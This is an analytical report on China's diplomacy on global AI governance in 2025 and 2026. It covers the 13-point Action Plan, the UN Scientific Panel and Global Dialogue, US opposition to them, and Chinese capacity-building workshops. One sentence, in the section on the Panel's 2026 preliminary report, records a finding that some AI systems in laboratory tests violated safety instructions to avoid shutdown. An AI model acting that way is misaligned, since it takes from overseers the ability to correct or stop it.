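# China's UN and multilateral diplomacy on AI governance in 2025

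## What China wanted from global AI governance

In 2025 the Chinese government used a series of international forums to press its views on the global governance of artificial intelligence (AI). This term usually refers to the rules, standards and institutions through which states, and to a lesser degree companies, try to steer the technology across borders. China backed two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on AI governance. At a conference in Shanghai it promoted a 13-point plan and proposed a new intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It also offered developing countries training and infrastructure, and joined other governments in statements on AI.

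The UN General Assembly is the widest of the forums, with 193 member states that have one vote each. Its resolutions on a subject like AI carry political weight but no legal force. China aligns itself there with the Group of 77 (2025) and China, the largest coalition of developing countries in the UN. Its rotating chair, held by Iraq in 2025, speaks for the group. BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China and reached eleven members when Indonesia joined in January 2025. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO) is a Eurasian political and security body whose members include China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Iran. *Full Text of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization Remarks of Xi Jinping* (Backer, 2025) reproduces the SCO's account of its founding in Shanghai in 2001. Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) has 21 member economies and is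 the only one of the smaller forums that includes the United States. *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (Fudan University, 2026) records that China's president, Xi Jinping, attended the APEC leaders' meeting in South Korea on 1 November 2025.

### From the 2023 initiative to the Global Digital Compact

Little of what China asked for in 2025 was new. Xi had announced a Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing gathering of partners in China's overseas infrastructure programme, according to the *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). China's ambassador to the UN forwarded it to the Secretary-General within days, in the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

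The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, centres on the claim that every country, whatever its strength or system of government, has an equal right to build and use AI. The Ministry opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, along with technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. It also wanted testing according to risk level, restraint by major countries in military uses, and AI that "always remains under human control". It supported discussions within the UN about an international institution to govern AI, which was more ambitious than anything in the plan that followed in 2025.

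In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, a US-led text that emphasized human rights and was backed by more than 120 other states (UN News, 2024). China followed with a resolution on capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions they need to use and govern AI. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, argued that most people in developing countries had no real access to the technology, according to China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024). More than 140 countries co-sponsored the text, as Xinhua reported in China Daily's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024), and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July 2024 as resolution 78/311.

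The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) is milder than the 2023 initiative, as one would expect of a text that no state voted against. The Assembly replaced the reference to "unilateral coercive measures" with a concern that actions inconsistent with international law "could hinder" AI development, and it called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". The text mentions human rights repeatedly, while the initiative does not use the term. The Assembly encouraged richer states to transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", so no state has to transfer anything, and it left out military AI. It supported a central role for the UN in international development cooperation, which is much narrower than a central role in governing AI. It also asked the Secretary-General for a report,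 funded from existing resources, on the difficulties developing countries face.

Two months later UN member states agreed the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding set of commitments on digital technology. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* traces it to *Our Common Agenda*, the Secretary-General's programme for renewing international cooperation, which proposed that states agree such a compact at a Summit of the Future. CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available* shows that the first draft already contained a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue. ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* reproduces the final text, which kept both and included a commitment to help developing countries "access, develop, use and govern" AI systems. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* summary adds a review in 2027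 and a promise to consider a global fund for AI. China therefore supported the panel and the dialogue in 2025 but did not originate them.

### Four recurring phrases

Chinese officials describe their position in a few set phrases. Each contains a demand on other states, though the wording can sound ceremonial.

"Sovereign equality" is a principle of the UN Charter. China gave its own definition in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025), which explains a wider programme of institutional reform that Xi launched that September. Under this definition, every country has the right to choose its social system and development path without outside interference, and to take part in global governance, make decisions in it and benefit from it as an equal. Applied to AI, these rights would require foreign governments to stay out of how a state uses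 and regulates AI at home, and wealthy states to share the rule-making.

In *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026), Arindrajit Basu, a researcher at Leiden University, argues that China sees AI governance as a way to entrench state control rather than protect individual liberties, and hopes to win developing countries over to that view. The evidence comes largely from China's record on internet governance and is thinner on AI itself, but nothing in the Ministry's definition rules out using AI governance to entrench state control. Chinese diplomats have since given sovereignty a commercial meaning too. In July 2026 Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without pressure to take sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). A Chinese position paper to another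 UN meeting that month called for equal AI sovereignty, according to Tao and Sun's *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026).

When China calls the UN the "main channel" for AI governance, it is asking other states to make AI rules there. Smaller groups such as the G7, a club of rich democracies, already issue their own AI principles, and Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that only a few states take part continuously in the most significant collaborations. In the General Assembly, developing countries hold most of the votes. The phrase does not exclude companies or researchers. Natorski finds that they join multilateral work on AI while states keep the final say over agendas, negotiations and implementation, an arrangement China can readily accept. The phrase also leaves room for bilateral talks.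 In September 2026, a reporter asked whether a new AI dialogue with the United States marked a change of position, and a Foreign Ministry spokesperson repeated the phrase and defended the bilateral channel too (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026).

Chinese officials call AI an "international public good". Economists define a public good as something that nobody can be prevented from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. AI only partly fits that definition. Anyone can copy an openly released model, but a chip busy with one task cannot do another, and its maker can refuse to sell it. The officials are so making a claim about how countries ought to share AI. Opening the Shanghai conference, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies,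 and complained of scarce chips and restrictions on the exchange of talent (Sobhan, 2025, *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*). WIPO's *Global Solidarity in the AI Era* (2025) lists his remedies as wider access, joint innovation and joint governance.

At home, Xi combined talk of cooperation on AI with calls to compete. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that AI could be an international public good and that China should help the Global South (developing countries) build its technical abilities. In the same speech, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he called for self-reliance in chips and software and for winning superiority in AI. A country can want both to lead a field and to spread its products widely, but the UN speeches alone don't show how much of China's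 approach is about competition.

China's competition with the United States is clearest in its complaint about "overstretching" national security. Ma Zhaoxu, a deputy foreign minister, used the word about AI at the UN on 25 September 2025, without naming a country. Less than two weeks earlier, the United States had added Chinese semiconductor and biotechnology firms, among others, to its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which American exporters may not sell controlled goods without a licence. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Adding Multiple Chinese Entities* accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". The ministry used the same phrase in April 2026 against a bill on chip-related hardware, in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. House Foreign Affairs Committee's Passage*. In January 2025 it had already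 opposed a US rule capping exports of AI chips to most countries, as Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025) reported. In effect, China wants the United States to loosen its technology controls. Ma did not say how to tell a legitimate security restriction from an overstretched one, so his principle does little to resolve disputes over particular controls.

### The Action Plan of July 2025

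The fullest list of Chinese proposals is the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), dated 26 July. Its formal publisher was the World AI Conference, together with a high-level meeting held alongside it, but Li opened the conference and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted the full text, so it is safe to read the plan as official thinking. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, notes that the central government did not issue the plan directly and that nobody has publicly identified a government body or mechanism to implement it. A commentary in China Daily (2025) credits China and "global partners" with initiating the plan, but the published text lists no signatories.

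The same commentary puts development at the centre of the plan, and points 1 to 7 support this reading, since they are nearly all about building AI and spreading its use. They cover digital infrastructure, joint research, and applications in manufacturing, health care, farming and poverty relief. Point 4 calls for clean power, networks, data centres and computing power, with a unified system of computing standards and particular help for the Global South. Point 6 proposes a possible global mechanism for sharing data, and point 7 proposes common standards for the energy and water that AI consumes.

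Two passages in the plan bear on the dispute over export controls. Point 2 calls on states to "reduce and remove technology barriers", which is milder than the Commerce Ministry's language, and the plan does not use the word "overstretching". Point 5, on open-source software, calls for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources". This wording implies that some technology is sensitive, which is more or less the American premise, but the plan does not specify who decides what is sensitive.

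Point 8 favoured established bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union and the International Organization for Standardization for work on technical standards, and called for industry to speed it up. Point 9 would make governments early users of AI in health care, education and transport, subject to regular safety assessments and strict protection of personal data.

Point 10 is devoted to safety. States would assess AI risks promptly and propose targeted measures to prevent and respond to them, with the goal of creating a widely recognised safety framework. They would "explore" categorised and tiered management, which means sorting AI systems by type and level of risk and handling each group differently. They would also build a system for testing and evaluating risks, share information about threats, and develop emergency responses. The remaining proposals are stronger data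 protection during training, more spending on research to make AI interpretable and safe, ways of tracing AI services to prevent misuse, and open platforms for exchanging good practice.

Concordia AI took this respectable list as a signal of strong support for international safety measures, but it is very general. Point 10 does not define the tiers, set a threshold at which a system would count as too dangerous, or specify who would do the testing or who would call whom in an emergency. The plan included none of the more specific material that was available. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* describes a safety framework that a Chinese standards committee issued in September 2024, partly to implement Xi's 2023 initiative. The risks it listed included the misuse of AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks and a future loss of human control. In Shanghai, during the same week as the conference,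 a group of Chinese and foreign scientists called for verifiable "red lines" that AI systems must not cross.

Point 11 endorses the Global Digital Compact, names the UN as the main channel, and calls for the panel and the dialogue to start early. Under point 12, "leading countries in AI", which plainly include China, would help developing countries through joint laboratories, training, shared datasets and platforms on which countries recognise each other's safety assessments. Point 13 invites companies, think tanks and researchers to take part. None of the thirteen points uses the term "human rights", which China had accepted in resolution 78/311.

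### The Global Governance Initiative and its application to AI

Five weeks after the Shanghai conference, Xi made AI part of a much broader plan for global governance. On 1 September 2025, at a meeting in Tianjin of SCO members and invited states, he proposed a Global Governance Initiative with five principles: sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and real action. In his speech, *Statement by H.E. Xi Jinping at the "Shanghai Cooperation Organization Plus" Meeting* (Xi, 2025), he attacked the "house rules of a few countries" and made only one offer on AI, a centre for cooperation on its applications. The Foreign Ministry's concept paper named AI as a priority, alongside financial reform, cyberspace, climate change, trade and outer space. The Ministry also insisted that reform did not mean overturning the existing order or building another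 framework outside it. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026), a comment on a later Chinese white paper, agrees that Beijing wants to rebalance the UN system towards developing countries, not replace it.

In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) applied each of the five principles to AI. He spoke on 25 September at the launch of the UN dialogue, in the same week that the United States rejected global governance of AI at the Security Council. Under sovereign equality, he asserted every country's right to develop AI and called for developing countries to have more say, so that governance would not be "the exclusive purview of wealthy nations". Under the rule of law, he objected to overstretched security claims and to AI as "an instrument of hegemony". Under multilateralism, he repeated the main-channel formula and added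 the goal of gradually building a global framework and standards with broad consensus. His discussion of the people-centred approach was mostly about letting all countries share AI's benefits and use it to drive their own development, and did not mention individuals or their rights against the state.

It is hard to say how many governments agree with all this. Participants at Tianjin expressed strong support for Xi's proposal, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Chairs the "SCO Plus" Meeting* (2025). StratNews Global reported that by June 2026 Chinese officials counted nearly 160 countries and international organisations as supporters. But both claims come from Chinese officials and concern the general principles. On AI specifically, Basu found in May 2026 that developing countries had not explicitly endorsed Beijing's diplomatic push, though many used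 Chinese AI products or attended Chinese seminars.

Under the last principle, real action, Ma promised steps to carry out the Global Digital Compact and resolution 78/311, and pointed to Chinese training programmes, a new "AI Plus" cooperation initiative and WAICO. He did not mention a sum of money. The concept paper had already given developed countries the duty of providing "more resources and public goods" and asked developing countries to do their best. It also described China as the biggest developing country. Chatham House noted that the 45-page white paper of June 2026 also included no major new financial commitment.

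## The UN as main channel: the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), as states had promised in the Global Digital Compact. The meeting that Ma addressed on 25 September launched one of these two bodies. If the UN is to be the main channel for AI governance, China has to work with both.

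### How resolution 79/325 works

The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments or employers. The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out the selection rules. The Secretary-General issues an open call with published criteria and draws up a list of 40 names, which the General Assembly then appoints. At most two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The Secretary-General must give "due consideration" to people whom governments nominate, but does not have to choose them. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest.

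The Panel assesses existing studies of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts but does no research of its own. It publishes one summary report a year, and shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need. The report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts can describe the evidence about a risk but cannot tell a government which law to pass. The Panel's two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, brief the General Assembly up to twice a year.

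The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days, attached to an existing UN conference and alternating between Geneva and New York. Companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside governments. The agenda includes safe AI systems, gaps in capacity, human rights, human oversight and open-source software. Participants do not negotiate rules, and two co-chairs write a summary afterwards. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue will not consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities until 2027.

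Neither body may deal with military AI, and neither has its own budget. The Secretary-General must support them from existing resources, supplemented by voluntary donations. Governments can ignore the Panel's reports.

### What the Group of 77 and China asked for

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, which began in January 2025. On 19 February, Iraq spoke for the developing countries in the Group of 77 (2025) and China and asked for a very different Panel, structured like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. In the IPCC, governments sit in the plenary, elect the bureau that leads the work, and approve the summary of each major report line by line. Iraq proposed a plenary of government representatives and a bureau elected by states, with independent experts in working groups below them. It did not specify whether the plenary would approve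 the Panel's reports, which is the most important power governments have in the IPCC.

On 14 March the Group of 77 (2025) defended this design as a balance between "political legitimacy and scientific credibility". In response to a paper by Costa Rica and Spain on possible elements of a deal, the bloc "strongly" rejected a selection committee for the Panel, arguing that states would elect the bureau and published criteria would govern the choice of scientists. It wanted governments to discuss regulation and standards in a track of the Dialogue separate from the one for academia, industry and civil society, and opposed even calling the two tracks "connected".

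| What the bloc asked for, February and March 2025 | What resolution 79/325 provides |
|---|---|
| A plenary of government representatives, as in the IPCC | No government plenary; 40 experts in a personal capacity |
| A bureau elected by states | Experts elect their own co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs |
| No selection committee | No committee; the Secretary-General proposes a list and the Assembly appoints |
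| Power to commission studies | Assessment of existing research only |
| A separate intergovernmental track in the Dialogue | One plenary for all participants, with a high-level segment for governments |
| Policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks from the Dialogue | A co-chairs' summary, then consultations in 2027 |
| No high-level review of either body | The Assembly may decide on their continuation during its review of the Compact |

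The bloc got its way on the committee but lost on most other points. The first revision (Rev1) still included an Independent Appointment Committee. The second, dated 4 June, replaced it with the Secretary-General's list and added the word "non-prescriptive", according to *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy.

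Even so, the bloc said in June that it could not support the text. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reported the refusal and attributed it to a wish for stronger support for developing countries in writing their own AI policies and laws. The organisation, which campaigns for human rights in digital policy, instead thought that Rev2 was already too centred on states, because outside groups had lost their role in selecting the Panel and kept only one plenary segment of the Dialogue. It also warned that excluding military AI might leave out systems with both civilian and military uses.

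Governments did gain influence over appointments, as Global Partners Digital said, but its warning about "a purely state-led selection process" overstates the change, since the Secretary-General draws up the list and the rules require expertise. The final text on the Dialogue was closer to what the organisation wanted than to the separate track the bloc had requested.

Two late changes favoured governments. Rev3 had limited each nationality to two panel members. The fourth revision (Rev4), the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, limited only affiliations, which could have let countries with many AI researchers take more seats. The adopted resolution limits both nationalities and affiliations, and it added "due consideration" for governments' nominees. Negotiators meanwhile lowered their ambitions for the outcome. Rev3 had foreseen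 consultations on an AI governance resolution, and Rev4 changed this to negotiations on a declaration, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). By August, only "common understandings" remained.

All these demands came from a bloc of well over a hundred countries. China does not appear to have published a position on how the Panel should be designed. During the talks its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke only in general terms. At an event on AI capacity-building on 6 May, he promised support for the UN's central role (China Daily, 2025). A government plenary would suit a country that wants states to have the final say, but it is unclear whether Beijing pressed for one or went along with its partners.

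At the adoption, Iraq said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" but insisted that this did not mean giving up on capacity-building or meaningful participation. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the outcome and stressed the Panel's scientific independence and the Dialogue's openness to participants outside government. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that the United States let the AI resolution through, although that same morning it demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only country to vote against it.

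### The Security Council and the launch of the Dialogue

The United States publicly hardened its position four weeks later. On 24 September the Security Council, which can discuss military AI, held a high-level meeting on AI. At the meeting, Ma called for AI to stay under human control at all times, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. He urged major powers to prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, and he wanted countries to cooperate against the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals.

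The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official English summary, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), is vaguer. It leaves out the arms race and the terrorists, and reports a call for countries to keep to "peaceful utilization" and controllability. Neither account mentions a limit that China would accept on its own weapons.

Ma also condemned "high fences around a small yard", a jab at the American slogan for tight export controls on a few sensitive technologies, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

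White House science and technology policy director Michael Kratsios told the same meeting that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He dismissed concern about existential risk as an "ideological fixation". According to CSIS, the Trump administration believes that global governance slows innovation and is open to Chinese influence. It would rather set standards in practice by selling American chips, models and services abroad. Kratsios offered to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure.

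Kratsios's speech broke with much of earlier American diplomacy. The first Trump administration had endorsed AI principles at the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and the Biden administration had led the Assembly's first AI resolution. His description of the new bodies as "centralized control" is also hard to reconcile with resolution 79/325, under which the Panel cannot prescribe anything and the Dialogue meets for two days a year, though he may have been objecting to what such bodies could become.

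The United States did not attend the launch of the Dialogue the next day, though Microsoft and Meta spoke there. Ma called the August resolution "a significant step forward" and hoped that the Dialogue and WAICO would reinforce each other. Iraq, again speaking for the bloc, asked for concrete steps to address unequal infrastructure and skills.

### Why China favours the UN

China's stated reasons are mostly the appeals to fairness that Premier Li Qiang and Ma made in 2025. Fu added a practical argument at another Security Council debate on 23 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he said that exclusive technology blocs split technical standards and leave countries with incompatible systems, which creates security risks for everyone.

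CSIS, by contrast, argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees UN-based governance as a chance to weaken American leadership in AI and build soft power, especially while Washington is withdrawing from international talks. It reasons that norms agreed by international consensus would dilute American influence. CSIS points to Ma's attacks on export controls and to the timing of the Action Plan, which China published three days after the White House published its own.

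I think these explanations are compatible. Developing countries' voting majority in the General Assembly gives them a larger voice and also suits China. The evidence for opportunism is weaker. CSIS itself observes that China took much the same line at the 2023 Bletchley summit in Britain and the Paris summit of February 2025, so American withdrawal did not create the policy, although it surely made it more rewarding. The argument about blunting American leadership also depends on what the UN bodies can do, and they cannot lift an export control or bind an American company. For now China can gain reputation and contacts from them, and perhaps some influence over the vocabulary of later agreements.

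The policy is cheap as well. A non-prescriptive Panel that may not touch military AI puts no more constraint on Beijing than on Washington.

### The Panel and the Dialogue in 2026

The next contest was over the Panel's members. Secretary-General António Guterres chose 40 people from a pool of candidates that he put at more than 2,600 in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. This time the United States asked for a recorded vote. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and another 72 member states did not vote.

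The American representative objected "with sovereignty in mind", citing the same principle that China invokes for the UN's role, and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Uruguay, now speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. Ukraine's narrower reservation concerned the Russian expert's links to state institutions, including a state-owned bank. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records these exchanges and a statement that China made on its own behalf, after the argument over the Panel's structure had ended. China's representative wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development.

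China, like the United States and Germany, has two members on the Scientific Panel, the maximum for any country. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) identifies the Chinese members as Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, and Song Haitao, from an AI institute in Shanghai.

States monitored the Panel once it started work. Its co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, briefed the Assembly in June. At that briefing, India's ambassador insisted that the Panel stay "firmly anchored" in the mandate that governments had agreed (Parvathaneni, 2026, *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*).

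The Panel released its first findings on 1 July, in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Some of them support China's case. The Panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models and depend on systems they cannot build or inspect. It argued that the AI divide, the gap between countries that can develop and use advanced AI and those that cannot, is partly a gap in influence over how the technology develops. Closing the divide would take sustained investment in states' own capacity.

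Other findings are less convenient for Beijing. The Panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and that companies in the two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. This puts China among the few countries where AI is concentrated. The Panel also warned that such concentration could enable "authoritarian capture", and it gave human rights a separate chapter. Its strongest warnings were that reliable methods for keeping highly autonomous systems under control are lacking, and that in laboratory tests some systems have violated safety instructions to avoid shutdown. Capacity-building was therefore one concern among several, which is less emphasis than China had asked for in February. A first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

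The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries attended, and the more than 3,000 participants included over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). China sent Li Lecheng, its minister of industry and information technology. The United States took part at working level, sending a senior adviser from Kratsios's office.

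Li repeated that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance. He offered help with AI technology and services, particularly to countries of the Global South, and called for governance frameworks and standards with broad consensus. Jia Guide, the ambassador in Geneva, asked the meeting to focus on capacity-building and in the same speech invited everyone to China's AI conference in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026).

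Panel members are supposed to be independent and serve in a personal capacity, but one Chinese account of the meeting describes them promoting their country. 中国电子报's *李乐成出席联合国首届人工智能治理全球对话* (2026), a report from an electronics-industry newspaper, says Chinese scientists from the Panel spoke in the thematic sessions and systematically presented China's achievements in AI, its governance experience and its international contributions. The newspaper does not quote the scientists, and it may have presented ordinary technical remarks as national promotion. Still, it evidently saw no problem with describing them as advocates for China.

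China's emphasis on capacity-building was popular with other governments, but much less so with other groups. More than 1,500 written submissions came in before the meeting. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. This helps to explain why it mattered so much in 2025 who took part. Capacity-building would have faced far less competition in a separate intergovernmental track.

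The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and the Assembly has not set a location for any later one. At its session opening in September 2027, the Assembly may decide whether to continue the arrangements for both bodies, although the current Panel members' terms run until February 2029.

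## Capacity-building for developing countries, and the BRICS and SCO statements

China's capacity-building programme predates the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Within two months of General Assembly resolution 78/311 on capacity-building, which China had proposed, the Chinese government and the UN Secretariat held a workshop in Shanghai for nearly 40 countries. In September 2024 Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All (the 2024 plan, separate from the 13-point Action Plan of July 2025). China has since added a group of supportive states at the UN, more workshops, and a scheme for spreading AI through the economy. Much of this has been promised but not yet delivered, and the best-documented part is short courses for foreign officials.

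### The 2024 plan and the Group of Friends

Wang (2024), in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, announced ten actions in five areas. China would connect AI and digital infrastructure across borders, bring AI into industry, train people, develop data and language resources, and share its methods for testing and certifying AI systems. On training, Wang promised ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. In the other four areas he said only that China was "ready" to cooperate, which commits it to very little. Concordia AI noted at the time that China also backed joint assessments of AI risk and compatible frameworks for carrying them out.

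In the same speech Wang proposed a "group of friends", the UN's name for an informal set of states that promote a cause together. China and Zambia launched the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building that December, according to *Foreign officials commend China's leadership in AI capacity-building* (Zhao, 2025). In April 2025 the two countries sent UN members and international organisations a questionnaire about what the Group should do. The event where Fu Cong spoke on 6 May 2025 was a meeting of the Group. *China stresses commitment to promoting AI governance* (Zhang, 2025) reported that China and Zambia hosted it in New York with the China Association for Science and Technology, as part of a UN forum on science and development.

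A year later, Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, reported four open meetings and three workshops in China, with nearly 200 representatives of member states. He also announced a workshop for Africa and the Asia-Pacific, planned for the end of May 2026 in Zhejiang province, with the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs as co-host.

Premier Li Qiang announced the AI Plus International Cooperation Initiative on 23 September 2025, at a UN meeting on development. It is named after a domestic programme, for which the Chinese cabinet had issued a three-year roadmap in August. In the *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks every country to run five "campaigns", on public well-being, science, industry, culture and training. Examples include telemedicine for remote regions and the digital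 preservation of cultural treasures. The text contains no budget, target or deadline, and each country can proceed according to its own conditions.

In *Address by Chinese Premier Li Qiang at the high-level meeting*, Li (2025) promised a funding programme for digital capacity-building within five years, but did not specify its size. He also said that China's Global Development Initiative had mobilised more than $23 billion in four years. That figure covers development projects of every kind, so it does not measure spending on AI.

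Xi made more specific promises in July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). He promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years, and 30 countries access to MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI. He also promised centres for cooperation on AI applications with six regional groupings, including the African Union, BRICS and the SCO.

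### Training and infrastructure so far

The workshops are short. The second, at Tsinghua University in Beijing in May 2025, ran from Monday to Saturday and had 37 participants representing 35 developing countries. The third, that October, drew officials from over 20 countries, according to *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025) describes a six-day programme of lectures, cultural activities and visits to robotics centres, universities and medical institutions. An official could see how Chinese AI is used and make useful contacts in that time, but could hardly learn how to build or audit a system.

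China's attendance figures are hard to reconcile. In *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, Fu (2025) told the May 2025 meeting that two seminars, in Beijing and Shanghai, had already drawn over 180 participants from more than 40 countries. The workshop the organisers numbered second opened six days later. Its participants and those of the third workshop would bring the total to well over 200, but in May 2026 Fu gave the total as "nearly 200". He may have left out Chinese experts and others who did not represent a member state. Some people may also have been counted twice. Ahmed Saleh, an Egyptian foreign ministry official at the October workshop, had also visited in May.

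It is also unclear whether China kept its promise of ten workshops and seminars. The numbered series had reached three by October 2025, and Chinese officials do not appear to have published a count of events toward the ten. They could reasonably include courses outside the series. The science ministry ran a two-week course in April 2026 for 21 participants from 12 developing countries, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *CGAIG Supported the Successful Hosting of the International Training Program* (2026). That course missed the 2025 deadline, but it shows that the Group's figures understate Chinese training as a whole.

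Xi's pledge works out at 1,000 places a year, which would be a large increase on anything in these figures. But the Ministry did not specify the courses' length or content, so a place might mean two weeks of technical instruction or a much shorter seminar.

Infrastructure is even harder to measure. In May 2025, Zambia's UN ambassador, Chola Milambo, credited China with help on weather warnings and farming, so some technology had evidently reached Zambia before Xi's MAZU pledge. In July 2026, China's planning agency published ten case studies of international AI cooperation, its third such set, alongside a new action plan on computing power, data and open-source software. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) gives no costs or results for the ten cases.

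Companies are probably the largest source of Chinese AI in other countries, through models that anyone can download. By February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had passed one billion downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, according to *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai. Developers had made more than 200,000 further models from them. The same report describes a Malaysian company, Skyvast Cloud, that runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models. These results are substantial, but they are not aid, and the download count includes rich countries. Yao describes publicly supported data centres in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America as something China should help build.

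No independent body appears to have evaluated the workshops. Praise for them comes mainly from participants whom Chinese officials or state media chose to quote. Saleh, for example, called three workshops in 15 months "remarkably fast" and said China was taking real steps. He has a point about the speed, since UN resolutions on development often lead to nothing. But neither his praise nor the attendance figures show whether participants' ministries regulated or used AI better afterwards.

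### Dependence and choice

Critics see a commercial and political purpose in China's capacity-building. *China-India relations + Exporting Chinese AI + Economic involution*, published by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, argues that Beijing provides infrastructure, technology and training abroad to lock in the market dominance of firms such as Huawei, while building support in multilateral forums for the Communist Party's state-led approach to technology.

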